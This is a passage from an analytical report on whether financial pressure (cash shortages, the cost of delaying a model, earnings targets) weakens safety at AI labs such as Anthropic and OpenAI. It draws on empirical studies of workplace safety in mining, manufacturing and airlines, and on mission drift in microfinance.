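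| Assumption | Lost per month | Over three months | Over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of growth depends on the new model; no customers leave | $0.3 billion | $0.9 billion | $3.6 billion |
| All growth depends on the new model; no customers leave | $0.6 billion | $1.8 billion | $7.2 billion |
| As above, and 5% of existing sales go to a rival | $0.9 billion | $2.6 billion | $10.6 billion |

These are illustrations, and the true cost could fall outside the range. It would be higher if a competitor launched a much better model during the delay. It could be close to zero if Anthropic were so short of chips that it could not serve the extra demand. Many customers might also wait a month, and the company would then soon catch up.

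Even the worst of these cases is small compared with Anthropic's cash, but it is large compared with its profits. Nolan reports an adjusted operating margin of 15% for the third quarter, which works out to a profit of about $2.5 billion before share-based pay and the donation charges. Much of the computing bill stays the same whether or not customers use the computers, so most of the lost revenue would come out of profit. In the third case, a one-month delay would cost about three months' adjusted profit.

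If Anthropic paused model development, it would still have to pay for most of the computing capacity it uses for that work. Kahn reports that it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, or about $1.6 billion a month. It could recover some of the money by using the chips to serve customers, which might be easy while chips are scarce. The larger loss would come later, when rivals released new models and Anthropic had not started building comparable ones.

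### Access to new money

Anthropic raised money easily in November. Two days before trading began, the company planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It then offered 980 million at $83, and the banks that ran the sale bought another 147 million. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the offering at $81.3 billion before those extra shares, more than the previous record of $75 billion, which SpaceX set in June.

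Including the extra shares, the offering raised $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders received the rest. Seven companies that sell chips or cloud computing paid another $26 billion in the private sale, bringing Anthropic's total to about $117.6 billion before fees.

Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on 19 November, their first day on the Nasdaq, 17% above the offer price, even as US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The day's highest price valued the company at more than $2 trillion. At that valuation, a 1% fall would cost shareholders more than $20 billion, about twice the highest estimate of a year's lost revenue in the table above. The company would lose no cash, but its managers' and staff's own shares would lose value. For a listed lab, the market's reaction to a delay may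 matter more than the lost sales.

OpenAI's plans for going public have changed several times. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. By mid-September the company had ruled out 2026 and was giving priority to safety, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). In early November Brockman said that OpenAI expected to be ready in 2027. The company has since narrowed that to the first half of the year.

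OpenAI's private fundraising has also become harder. EconoTimes reports that the company has cut the amount it is trying to raise, lowered its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, and yet to complete the smaller round. Safety may well have been a reason for postponing the listing, but weak investor demand would also have been a reason, and the public record does not show whether OpenAI acted on one or both.

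These shifts matter for any test that uses time to funding. An assessor looking back from December would record OpenAI as at least four months from a listing in August, though people inside the company had been told then that it might come sooner. For each lab-quarter, the test should use the funding date that managers expected at the time, even if they turned out to be wrong.

### Rich this year, stretched by 2030

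The proceeds of the listing and the $146.6 billion available in September give Anthropic about $264 billion, before fees and any cash it has earned or spent since. Whether that is a lot depends on the period it has to cover. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports the payment schedule from a November amendment, which put the total for compute commitments slightly higher than before.

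| Period from 30 September 2026 | Payments due | Obligation cover |
|---|---|---|
| Next 12 months | $70.7 billion | 374% |
| To the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion | 59% |
| To 2045 | $900.9 billion | 29% |

Anthropic could make all these payments from its reserves over the next year and still have more than $190 billion. Without revenue from customers, it would be about $187 billion short by the end of 2030. At its third-quarter rate of sales, it would take in roughly $288 billion over that period, so covering the shortfall would take about 65% of its revenue. The rest would have to cover salaries, sales and every other cost, which would be very tight.

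Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same calculation for it while its prospectus remains confidential, but public information suggests a different kind of pressure. OpenAI still has to persuade private investors, so in late 2026 a shortage of cash is a more plausible threat to its commitments than to Anthropic's, which are more plausibly threatened by the cost of delay.

A single "pressure score" would hide this difference. Averaging Anthropic's unlimited runway with its thin long-term cover would make the company look moderately stretched, which is wrong for both the short term and the long term. Assessors should instead use runway and time to funding to test whether a shortage of cash explains the pressure, and growth, market share and long-term cover to test whether the cost of delay does.

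## How cash, demand and earnings targets affect safety in other industries

Company accounts can show that a lab is short of money or that a month's delay would cost it billions, but they cannot show that either condition makes the lab less careful. Frontier labs have too short a history to settle the question. Mines, factories and airlines have reported accidents to regulators for decades, and economists have matched those reports to the companies' finances. Most of these studies find that work becomes more dangerous when money is short, and some find that this also happens when business is booming. These findings are compatible because safety takes both money and time, and a busy firm may be short of time.

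### How much safety a firm will pay for

The model below simplifies one built for mining in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025). Suppose a firm must decide how many weeks of safety work to do before it sells a new product.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | Weeks of safety work |
| π(s) | Probability of a serious accident after s weeks of work; each week lowers it by less than the week before |
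| L | What the accident would cost the firm itself |
| c | Cash the firm spends on a week of safety work |
| m | Profit the firm gives up for each week of delay |
| λ | The extra value of a dollar today when cash is scarce; zero for a firm with plenty |

The firm chooses s to make its total expected cost as small as possible:

π(s)L + (1 + λ)(c + m)s

The first term is the expected loss from an accident and the second is the cost of preventing one. One more week of work reduces the expected loss by −π′(s)L, where π′(s) is the change in probability that the week brings (a negative number). The same week adds (1 + λ)(c + m) to the cost of prevention. The firm keeps adding weeks while the saving exceeds the cost, so it stops when the two are equal:

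−π′(s)L = (1 + λ)(c + m)

Because each week of delay achieves less than the one before, anything that raises the right-hand side makes the firm stop sooner. A cash shortage raises λ, and a boom raises m because each week of delay means losing more profit. But a boom also brings in cash, which lowers λ, so we can't tell from theory alone whether it makes a firm more or less careful.

An example with invented numbers shows the size of these effects. Suppose an accident would cost the firm $1 billion, a week of safety work costs $2 million in cash, and the risk of an accident after s weeks of that work is π(s) = 0.1e^(−0.5s). The risk starts at 10%, and each week removes about 39% of the remaining risk. The firm then accepts a risk equal to the full cost of a week of safety work divided by $500 million.

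| Situation | λ | m | Full cost per week | Weeks of safety work | Risk the firm accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of cash, normal sales | 0 | $3 million | $5 million | 4.6 | 1% |
| Cash shortage, normal sales | 1 | $3 million | $10 million | 3.2 | 2% |
| Plenty of cash, boom | 0 | $8 million | $10 million | 3.2 | 2% |
| Cash shortage, boom | 1 | $8 million | $20 million | 1.8 | 4% |

In this example, a cash shortage and a boom each double the risk. A boom that ends a firm's shortage moves the firm from the second row to the third, and its risk stays the same. A milder boom that ended the shortage but raised m only to $5 million would cut the risk to 1.4%.

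### When money is short

The broadest evidence on cash comes from *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016). Cohn and Wardlaw matched a US government survey of workplace injuries to company accounts for 2002 to 2009, covering 25,380 workplaces at 2,251 firms, and compared the same workplace in different years. When a firm's debt rose by one standard deviation, or about 22% of its assets, its injury rate the following year was 5.6% higher, relative to the average. Injuries serious enough to make the worker miss at least a day of work rose by 6.5%.

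A badly run firm may both borrow heavily and hurt its workers, so debt might not be the cause of the injuries. Cash balances and cash flow showed no relation to injuries once the researchers compared each workplace with itself over time. An earlier study by Randall Filer and Devra Golbe found fewer safety violations at firms with more debt, but it had a small sample and did not compare each workplace with itself.

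Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked for events that gave some firms cash, or took it away, for reasons unrelated to safety. They compared workplaces affected by each event with similar ones that were not. Each estimate below is the change in injuries associated with a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow.

| Event | Who gained or lost cash | Change in injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
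| US tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Firms with foreign profits gained | 8.7% fewer | The size of the gain is an assumption |
| Credit crunch, 2007–08 | Firms with a lot of debt falling due lost | 11.9% more | The affected workplaces were already on a different trend |
| Oil price swings, 2002–09 | Non-oil workplaces of oil companies gained when prices rose | 8.4% fewer | Only 150 affected workplaces, at 19 firms |

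None of these tests would be convincing alone, but together they are harder to dismiss because the three events hit different firms, and a hidden cause would have to produce the same pattern each time.

Safety is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. The US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed cost-cutting for the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers, because the company had decided not to replace a worn valve. Such savings can be expensive even for shareholders. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury costs the firm roughly $99,000, though they warn that the figure depends on many assumptions. In the model, a firm with a high λ accepts that later cost because it needs the money now.

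Lenders can create the same pressure. Many loans include covenants, such as a promise to keep the borrower's net worth above a set level. If the borrower breaches a covenant, the lender can demand early repayment, and it can use that threat to press for cost cuts. *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety* (Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar, 2023) covers 2,049 US firms between 2000 and 2017. Firms just above and just below a covenant's threshold should be much alike, so the lender's new power is probably the cause of any jump in accidents at the threshold.

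Accidents rose by 22% in the year after a breach, and safety penalties rose by 83%. The increase in accidents appeared only at firms that had no credit rating or were already deep in debt, and it was weaker where unions were strong. The accident data come from enforcement actions by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. Workers' complaints can trigger those actions, so part of the rise may reflect more complaints from staff angered by job cuts.

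Airlines are a closer parallel to AI in one respect, because their accidents can kill customers as well as employees. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, so the cost of a crash could not be what lowered the margin. She also controlled for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience and other operating conditions.

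Airlines with lower margins had more accidents and more "incidents", which are hazardous events that don't cause death, serious injury or major damage. The link was strongest at small and midsize carriers. This fits the model if large airlines could borrow more easily in a bad year, though large and small airlines may also differ in other ways that explain the pattern. Earlier studies with less data had found little connection between airline finances and accidents.

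### When business is booming

If only cash mattered, firms should be safest when they are selling the most. Metal mines are a good test of this because world markets set the price of gold or copper, and no single US mine can move it. Charles and colleagues matched the prices of 16 metals between 1983 and 2015 to each mine's quarterly reports.

When a metal's price rose by 1%, the mines producing it increased their working hours by 0.33% in the next quarter. Injuries per hour worked rose by 0.15%, so a 20% price increase would raise the injury rate by about 3%. Inspectors on routine visits also found 0.13% more safety violations. Violations that they blamed on serious negligence increased too, although the paper gives two incompatible figures for how much.

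The researchers ruled out several other explanations. The most severe injuries, which are hard to hide, also rose in good times, so the increase did not just reflect workers reporting more injuries when they were less afraid of losing their jobs. New recruits cannot fully explain it, because injuries also rose among people who had worked at the mine for more than six months. Future prices had no effect on current injuries, as one would expect if prices were the cause.

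A higher metal price gives a mine more cash and also makes each hour of production more valuable. To separate the two effects, Charles and colleagues studied mines whose parent company also owned mines producing a different metal. If the price of silver rises, a company that owns a silver mine and a gold mine has more money to spend on both, but an hour's work at the gold mine is worth no more than before. In the model, this is a fall in λ at the gold mine with no change in m.

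Injuries at such mines fell by 0.021% for each 1% rise in the price of the metals from the company's other mines. The price of a randomly chosen metal that the company did not produce had no effect. Cohn and Wardlaw's oil test has the same design, since a higher oil price helps a furniture factory only by making its owner richer. Injuries again fell when the owner had more money.

So extra cash by itself makes workplaces safer. A rise in the price of what a mine produces also brings in cash, but injuries go up, so the incentive to produce more must outweigh the safety benefit of the cash. We can't tell from the estimates by how much. Parent companies pass on an unknown share of a windfall, so the 0.021% figure may greatly understate the effect of each dollar on safety.

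Charles and colleagues also found that booms harmed safety about twice as much at mines belonging to a group as at independent mines. A 1% price rise increased the injury rate by 0.164% at group mines and 0.074% at independent ones, although the difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. A likely reason is that group mines could already draw on their owner's money, so they had no cash shortage for the boom to relieve. By the same logic, a commercial boom might harm safety more at an AI lab with a rich parent than at one that had been short of money.

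Booms do not always increase injuries. Li and Liang (2022), in *Can Exports Be Pain Relievers?*, studied US manufacturers whose export markets had lowered trade barriers, and found that an extra $1,000 of exports per worker reduced the injury rate by 0.7%. Lower trade barriers tend to last, so factories may have had time to buy safer machines, whereas mine operators have to hurry before the price falls again. This cannot fully explain the difference, however, because Charles and colleagues cite a study by David Hummels and others in which lasting export growth raised injuries.

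The difference may depend on the kind of safety a business needs. A firm can buy equipment with the proceeds of a boom, but training and inspection take time away from production. AI labs need both kinds of safety. Protecting model weights mostly takes money and skilled staff, while testing a model before release also takes time.

### When a company has a forecast to meet

Listed companies are also under pressure to meet earnings forecasts, because investors punish even small misses. When eBay missed analysts' forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent a share, its stock fell 22%. Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel give this example in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post summarizing their 2017 study of whether managers compromise workers' safety to meet forecasts.

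According to The Pump Handle, a public health blog, the study's sample covered 868 companies and 35,350 establishment-years (one workplace observed for one year) between 2002 and 2011. The researchers identified firms that had met the analysts' forecast exactly or beaten it by no more than two cents a share. Other research had shown that such firms often adjust their operations or accounts to reach the target.

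Injury rates at firms that only just met their earnings forecasts were 5% to 15% higher than at other firms, with an average difference of about 12%. The typical workplace at these firms had 4.24 cases per 100 workers, compared with 3.69 elsewhere, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. The extra injuries coincided with higher output per worker and cuts in discretionary spending, which includes training and maintenance. Companies do not publish what they spend on safety, so these cuts are only indirect evidence that they spent less on it.

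A firm that narrowly missed its forecast was presumably under much the same pressure as one that just met it, but the comparison group includes firms that narrowly missed. The gap between the groups therefore reflects what companies did to reach the target as well as the pressure they felt. Managers who refused to cut corners may have missed their forecasts as a result, which would put their firms in the comparison group.

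Airline data show a similar pattern. Madsen's study of 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007 found that carriers were safest when their results were far above or far below their profit goal (described in BYU News, *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*). Each 10% of distance from the goal, in either direction, went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. This complicates Rose's finding. If Madsen is right, an airline with terrible results may be safer than one with mediocre results, because cutting corners would not get it to its target.

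For an AI lab, the size of a likely shortfall would therefore be more informative than the size of its losses. A lab about to miss its revenue forecast by 2% has much more reason to rush out a model this quarter than one about to miss by 30%.

The pressure on workers was weaker where injuries cost the firm more. Among companies that only just met their forecasts, injury rates were 6.4% lower where unions had a larger presence and 4.8% lower in states with expensive workers' compensation insurance. Companies that relied on government contracts also had fewer injuries, since agencies can reject bidders with poor safety records. AI labs face few similar checks, and in Anthropic's case the federal government withdrew its business because the company kept a safety restriction.

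### Whether outside scrutiny helps

The analysts who forecast companies' earnings also monitor the companies. In *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, Bradley, Mao and Zhang (2018) used the same injury records as Caskey and Ozel to compare firms by how many analysts followed them. Heavy coverage (the 75th percentile) was associated with 16.4% fewer injuries than light coverage (the 25th). The result held after they accounted for firms' attempts to meet forecasts.

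To check whether analysts simply prefer well-run companies, Bradley and colleagues looked at firms that lost analysts because a brokerage had closed or merged, a reason unrelated to safety at those firms. Injury rates at the affected workplaces ended up 33.2% higher than at similar ones. Firms with more analysts were also more likely to tie executives' pay to safety and to discuss safety on calls with investors.

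These findings are compatible with Caskey and Ozel's, because one company can experience both effects. More analysts mean more people who may notice a bad safety record, while a forecast just within reach gives managers a reason to cut corners that quarter. But Abdulsalam, in *Do Financial Analysts Influence Employee Treatment?*, also used brokerage mergers and found that companies treated their employees significantly better after losing analysts. Employee treatment covers more than injuries, which may explain the conflict, but the result still leaves the benefit of scrutiny in doubt.

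Research on stock market listing itself is just as divided. In *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?*, Liang, Qi and colleagues (2022) found fewer injuries at listed firms than at comparable private ones. They attributed the difference to attention from journalists and regulators. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed firms than at private ones. Regulators also inspected listed firms more often outside the normal schedule and fined them more heavily.

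Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, came to the opposite conclusion about coal. They studied US mines that became part of a listed company through a purchase or an IPO. Output per hour then rose by 13.2%, worth about $3.2 million a year to the average mine. Violations linked to unlikely but serious accidents increased by nearly 57%, and deaths rose fourfold relative to the sample's average. The mines with the biggest gains in productivity also had the biggest increases in violations.

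All of this happened while coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry's explanation is that shareholders cannot easily tell whether poor results come from low prices or bad managers, so managers protect themselves by pushing for output and accepting risks that will probably never materialise. This is consistent with the finding that high metal prices cause injuries, because Charles and colleagues compared the same mine at different prices, whereas Gilje and Wittry compared listed with private ownership.

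The coal and newspaper results may both be right because they measure different dangers. Gilje and Wittry found no sign that listed companies took more risk of the most common accidents, the kind reporters and inspectors would notice; the added risk came from rare events. If the pattern holds beyond coal, a listed company could improve its published safety record while becoming more likely to have a disaster. This is the most worrying result in the literature for AI labs, but it comes from one industry, and deaths are rare enough that a few accidents can change the estimate a lot.

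Jonathan Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Malcolm Wardlaw found that injury rates fell significantly after private equity firms bought companies listed on the stock market. These buyouts usually add debt, which should raise injury rates, so something else must have more than offset that effect. One possible reason is that the companies no longer had to meet quarterly earnings forecasts. Another, suggested by UCLA Anderson Review, is that the new owners want a clean safety record to show buyers when they resell the company.

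Going public can also change who works at a company. Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) compared firms that completed an IPO with firms that filed for one and then withdrew. Some withdrew when the stock market fell shortly after they filed, so he could use those market movements to separate the effect of going public from other differences between the two groups. After going public, companies produced less valuable patents of their own. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive, but the companies also hired new inventors and bought inventions from outside.

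Bernstein did not study safety, but his result is relevant because a lab's promises depend partly on staff who would resign if it broke them. If a stock market listing makes those staff rich enough to leave anyway, the lab has less to lose by breaking its promises.

### How far this applies to AI labs

These findings may apply to AI labs because AI safety work shares the features that make safety vulnerable in other industries. It costs money now, its benefits are uncertain and distant, and much of it delays a product. If labs respond as mines and factories do, a cash shortage or a high cost of delay should weaken their safety work.

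The biggest difference between these industries and AI is how often things go wrong. About one worker in 25 was hurt each year at the firms that Caskey and Ozel studied. A manager who cuts training there will see more injuries fairly soon, and the firm will pay for them. Nobody can observe the rate of AI catastrophes in the same way, so a lab does not know the model's π(s), or how much another week of testing would lower it.

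Safety work at an AI lab is probably easier to cut because no one can prove that the cut was dangerous. But this uncertainty also makes the beliefs of people at the company matter more. A lab whose leaders think the risk is large may keep paying for safety through a bad year, even if a mine with the same finances would not. Studies of injuries cannot measure that effect, because mine managers already know that falling rocks are a danger.

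Fatal accidents are hard to study because they are rare. The airlines in Rose's study each averaged 0.165 a year, or about one every six years. That was too few for a precise estimate even with 30 years of data, so she combined fatal accidents with the more common non-fatal ones. An equivalent study of AI would have to count near misses, skipped tests and similar lapses. It would also have to assume that small and large failures have the same causes, which is less certain for AI than for aircraft.

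Most victims of an AI catastrophe would also be people outside the lab, who can do little beforehand except press for regulation. Injured employees, by contrast, can demand higher pay, join a union or claim compensation, all of which raise L, the loss that falls on the firm. Caskey and Ozel's results suggest that earnings pressure does more harm where injuries cost the company less, so it could affect AI safety more than it affects workplace injuries.

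There is some direct evidence that financial pressure can also increase harm to outsiders. A 2022 study by Jacob Thomas and others, described in UCLA Anderson Review, found that US companies released 15% more toxic pollution when they only just met or beat their earnings forecasts. Pollution harms neighbours who are neither customers nor staff. But it is a routine harm that regulators count, so the study doesn't show whether financial pressure also makes rare harms more likely.

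The model also gives a reason to doubt that financial pressure affects safety much when the firm bears little of the loss from an accident. Suppose the accident in the earlier example would cost the firm only $100 million, with everyone else bearing the rest. With plenty of cash and normal sales, the first week of safety work would then save the firm an expected $3.9 million but cost it $5 million. The firm would therefore do no voluntary safety work even in good times, and would have none to cut when money was short. AI labs do spend money on safety, so they must have other reasons, such as their staff's convictions, their customers' demands or fear of regulation. Injury data cannot settle whether financial pressure weakens those reasons.

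A company's value also affects how much it can lose in a disaster. Shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so a company worth $2 trillion bears at most a fifth of a $10 trillion disaster, and one worth $100 billion bears at most a hundredth. Success therefore gives a lab more to protect but also makes delay more expensive. A lab close to bankruptcy has little to protect and may gamble on a risky release. This is another reason to expect a severe cash shortage to be dangerous, and Rose mentions economic models of this kind of gamble.

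None of these studies examines public commitments. An injury rate can rise because hundreds of supervisors each skip a check, without anyone deciding to be less safe. Weakening a published commitment usually takes a deliberate decision by senior people who know that critics will compare the old and new versions. That should make commitments harder to erode than everyday practice, so financial pressure should show up first as hurried tests and missed steps. But a lab can usually rewrite its own commitments, whereas a mine cannot change the rules its regulator sets. Microfinance lenders and benefit corporations are better comparisons on this point because they also made public promises about their purpose.

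Even if the effects were as large at AI labs, they would be hard to detect. Suppose a lab has a 10% chance of weakening a commitment in an ordinary quarter. A 12% increase, the average that Caskey and Ozel found for injuries, would raise that to 11.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 10,000 lab-quarters with financial pressure and as many without it. Six labs observed for three years provide 72 lab-quarters in total. If half of those were under pressure, the pressure would have to raise the chance of a weakening from 10% to nearly 40% for the researcher to have the same chance of detecting it.

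## Mission drift in microfinance, social enterprises and benefit corporations

Like AI labs, some companies in other industries have said publicly that they exist to do more than make money. Hybrid organisations pursue a social purpose and fund themselves by selling something. The usual worry about them is mission drift, in which the commercial purpose gradually displaces the social one. Researchers have measured it best in microfinance, the business of making very small loans to poor people, where several lenders started with grants and later listed on a stock exchange. In the best-known cases, the company was not running out of cash when its mission drifted, and two of the lenders had drifted before they sold any shares to the public.

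### How drift happens

A lender might be set up to help the poorest people in a region. Its borrowers pay interest because they want credit, and its investors supply capital because they want a return. Neither group gives the lender more money for serving poorer people. If the lender moves towards shopkeepers who can handle bigger loans, its income rises and nobody who pays it has a reason to complain.

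The lender can also drift from its mission without anyone deciding to abandon it, because financial results are easier to measure than changes in poverty. Managers see figures for interest income, growth and late payments every month, but finding out whether borrowers have become less poor takes years of research. So the lender sets targets for what it can count, pays bonuses to staff who meet them and promotes the people who earn the bonuses. After a few years its senior staff are mostly experts in growth, and colleagues who ask about poverty have no figures to support them. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the same measurement problem in companies with a legal duty to the public, since whatever benefit they choose will probably be much harder to measure than profit.

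*The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) describes two accountability problems behind mission drift. A hybrid organization has to meet both social and financial objectives, and it has to answer to several groups whose interests may conflict. The paper also distinguishes between differentiated and integrated hybrids. Wolf and Mair (2019) explain that a differentiated hybrid has separate activities for profit and for its social mission, as when a museum's shop pays for its exhibitions, while an integrated hybrid pursues both goals through one activity, as a microlender does.

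Drift looks different in each type. Managers of a differentiated hybrid can cut the mission's budget, so outsiders should watch it. In an integrated hybrid, every sale supposedly serves the mission, so outsiders have to look at who the customers are, what they pay and how the company treats them. An AI lab has features of both. Product sales pay for its safety research, but its leaders may also believe that selling a carefully built model is part of the mission, which would let them describe almost any growth as progress.

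Cornforth (2014), in *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises*, groups strategies for resisting drift into those that keep commercial and social work in separate parts of the organisation and those that integrate the two, for instance by choosing and training staff who care about both. The Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that some integrated hybrid organisations sustain both kinds of work, though they can struggle to raise capital.

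### When change is adaptation

An organisation that never changes may fail at its mission too. *Anchors Aweigh* (Grimes, Williams and Zhao, 2019) defines mission drift as a gap that outsiders perceive between what an organisation does and what they think it stands for. Outsiders then judge separately whether the organisation is still true to itself and whether it is responding to a changing world. Blockbuster, the video rental chain, failed on the second because it did not offer online DVD rental until 2004, seven years after Netflix was founded.

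This resembles the argument that AI companies weaken their commitments because they are learning, and it is just as easy to abuse. Grimes and colleagues argue that outsiders judge a change more kindly when leaders coordinate and announce it, because it looks like a deliberate extension of the mission. A company with a good explanation can therefore retreat a long way without seeming to drift. This is a reason for assessors of AI commitments to judge a change by what the old and new promises allow, and to give little weight to how well the public received it.

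Grimes and colleagues also predict a U-shaped relationship between an organisation's resources and changes to the core of its business. Such changes are most likely when resources are very scarce or very abundant, and least likely when the organisation can cover its costs but has little to spare. When resources are scarce, it depends on outsiders who may not share its values, and its leaders turn their attention to what those outsiders want. When resources are abundant, discipline loosens and leaders can afford grand new projects, as when AOL used its soaring share price to buy Time Warner.

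Grimes and colleagues support the curve with company anecdotes and earlier research, including Nohria and Gulati's study of slack, but do not test it. They also give no figures for "scarce" or "abundant", so an assessor would have to set those thresholds before looking at the outcomes.

### Why small loans are under pressure

Most studies of microfinance use average loan size to measure drift, on the theory that poorer people borrow less. Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance Mission Drift?*, derive what should happen to loan size from a standard model of a bank's profits. Leaving out deposits and risk, their equation becomes:

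average loan = (profit per client + cost per client) ÷ margin

The margin is the interest rate the lender charges minus the rate it pays for its funds. The invented figures below show what a lender can do when its investors want twice as much profit per client.

| Lender's response | Profit per client | Cost per client | Margin | Average loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | $20 | $80 | 20% | $500 |
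| Make bigger loans | $40 | $80 | 20% | $600 |
| Cut costs | $40 | $60 | 20% | $500 |
| Charge more | $40 | $80 | 24% | $500 |

A microfinance lender can try to satisfy its investors by making bigger loans, cutting costs or charging more. If it makes bigger loans, it will probably end up with better-off clients. If it cuts costs, it can keep serving the same people on the same terms, provided the savings do not come from training or fair treatment. If it charges more, it keeps its poor clients but takes the extra profit from them. Average loan size, the standard test for mission drift, detects only the first response, so a lender can pass the test while its clients become worse off.

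A rise in average loan size can also look like mission drift when the mission is succeeding, because clients who prosper may borrow more. Researchers therefore also look at the shares of borrowers who are women and who live in rural areas, and at whether loans go to individuals or to groups whose members guarantee one another.

### What the studies found

Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch (2007), in *Financial Performance and Outreach*, examined 124 lenders in 49 countries, using one observation of each from between 1999 and 2002. Across the whole sample, they found no significant link between covering costs and making larger loans. The picture changed when they separated lenders by method:

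| Lending method | Lenders | Average loan | Women borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 56 | $1,220 | 46% |
| Small groups | 48 | $431 | 75% |
| Village banks (one large group per branch) | 20 | $149 | 88% |

Lenders to individuals were the only type with a positive average return on assets, and they served the fewest women. Among them, those that covered their costs made smaller loans and served more women than those that did not. However, the larger lenders to individuals made bigger loans and served fewer women. The researchers warned that data from a single point in time are poorly suited to studying drift, which happens over time. A large lender may have served better-off people from the start.

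*Microfinance Meets the Market* (2009), by the same three economists, compares 346 lenders with nearly 18 million borrowers by type of owner. The table gives the median for nonprofits and for banks.

| Measure | Nonprofits | Banks |
|---|---|---|
| Average loan, as a share of a poor household's yearly income | 48% | 224% |
| Women borrowers | 85% | 52% |
| Yearly running costs per borrower | $156 | $299 |
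| Running costs, as a share of loans | 26% | 12% |
| Interest rate after inflation | 25% | 13% |
| Subsidy per borrower | $233 | $0 |
| Return on equity | 3.4% | 10.0% |

Nonprofits spent about half as much per borrower as banks did, but twice as much per dollar lent, because their loans were so small. They had to charge higher interest rates as a result, so high rates are not proof of greed. In this sample, the lenders most devoted to the poor charged the most.

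More than half of the nonprofits made a profit, and those that did resembled the rest. Their median loan was 60% of a poor household's income, and 86% of their borrowers were women. So a lender can cover its costs and still serve poor women. Unlike most banks, nonprofits cannot legally distribute profits to owners, which may weaken their incentive to seek richer clients. The data cannot establish this, because banks may have chosen a different market from the start. Participation was also voluntary, and Grameen Bank, the Bangladeshi pioneer of microfinance, did not take part.

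Mersland and Strøm could better track change over time, using 1,159 observations of 379 lenders in 74 countries that rating agencies had collected on visits between 1998 and 2008. The average loan did not grow, although income per person in developing countries nearly doubled over the period. Group lending and rural lending increased, but a smaller share of lenders reported a preference for lending to women.

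Yet Mersland and Strøm did find pressure to drift. When a lender's profit per client rose by one standard deviation, its average loan rose by about half a standard deviation. When its cost per client rose by one standard deviation, its average loan rose by 0.85 of a standard deviation. They concluded that inefficient lenders are the most likely to drift, and that falling costs had cancelled out the pressure from profit across the industry. Part of this association is arithmetic, since a bigger loan normally brings in more profit and costs more to manage. They tried to remove that effect by using the previous year's figures and national economic data, but described the national data as weak for this purpose.

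*Mission Drift in Microfinance* (2009), however, found signs of drift among lenders that were commercialising rapidly, using 2007 data on 600 lenders in 84 countries. Their average loans were larger, which reflected a change in who their clients were. Both findings can be true, because new lenders with tiny loans can keep the industry's average loan size flat while older or more commercial lenders move towards richer clients. Mersland and Strøm acknowledge that lenders with smaller loans may have joined their sample late.

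Similarly, if new AI companies keep publishing safety frameworks, the average framework may look stable while the leading labs weaken theirs. Tracking each company separately would reveal this.

### Compartamos

Compartamos, a Mexican lender founded in 1990 with the help of grants, sold shares to the public in April 2007. CGAP, a donor group that had funded it, reported in *CGAP Reflections on the Compartamos Initial Public Offering* (2007) that investors had asked for 13 times as many shares as were on sale, and that most buyers were ordinary commercial investors. Existing owners, who had paid about $6 million for all their shares, sold 30% of the bank and made about $450 million from the sale.

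Compartamos's borrowers were paying 94% a year in interest and tax, and almost a quarter of the bank's interest income in 2005 was profit. Muhammad Yunus, who founded Grameen Bank and shared the 2006 Nobel Peace Prize with it, said he was "shocked". Supporters replied that profit had paid for growth from 60,000 customers in 2000 to more than 800,000 in 2007, and that those people would otherwise have had worse options. But Cull and colleagues note that Compartamos could have charged much less and still expanded, though more slowly.

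The listing did not cause Compartamos's high interest rates, which began years earlier. According to *Outsize Returns From Investing in Microfinance* (Salmon, 2007), Compartamos raised its rates to 100% during Mexico's 1995 financial crisis and kept them high after the crisis ended. A shortage of money may have prompted the increase, but it cannot explain why rates stayed high for another 12 years, when high profits were paying for rapid growth. An AI lab might likewise suspend a safety practice in an emergency and then not restore it because it prefers to work without it.

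Commercial investors did not impose the policy either. Just before the sale, organisations with a development mission held more than two thirds of Compartamos. According to CGAP, the bank's founding charity owned 39.2%, a fund run by the nonprofit ACCION owned 18.1%, and the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank Group, owned 10.6%. CGAP still had serious doubts about whether Compartamos "gave appropriate weight to its clients' interests" when these conflicted with shareholders' interests. Owners with a social purpose can also come to depend on the profits, especially if they plan to spend them on other good works.

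Three and a half years later, an insider at Compartamos argued in CGAP's *Are We Drifting Yet?* that critics had been wrong about the listing. The number of clients had almost tripled to 1.75 million, 98% of them were still women, and the average loan was almost unchanged at $391. The interest rate had fallen to 68% before tax, or just under 80% including tax. Return on equity was 41%, about three quarters of its earlier level.

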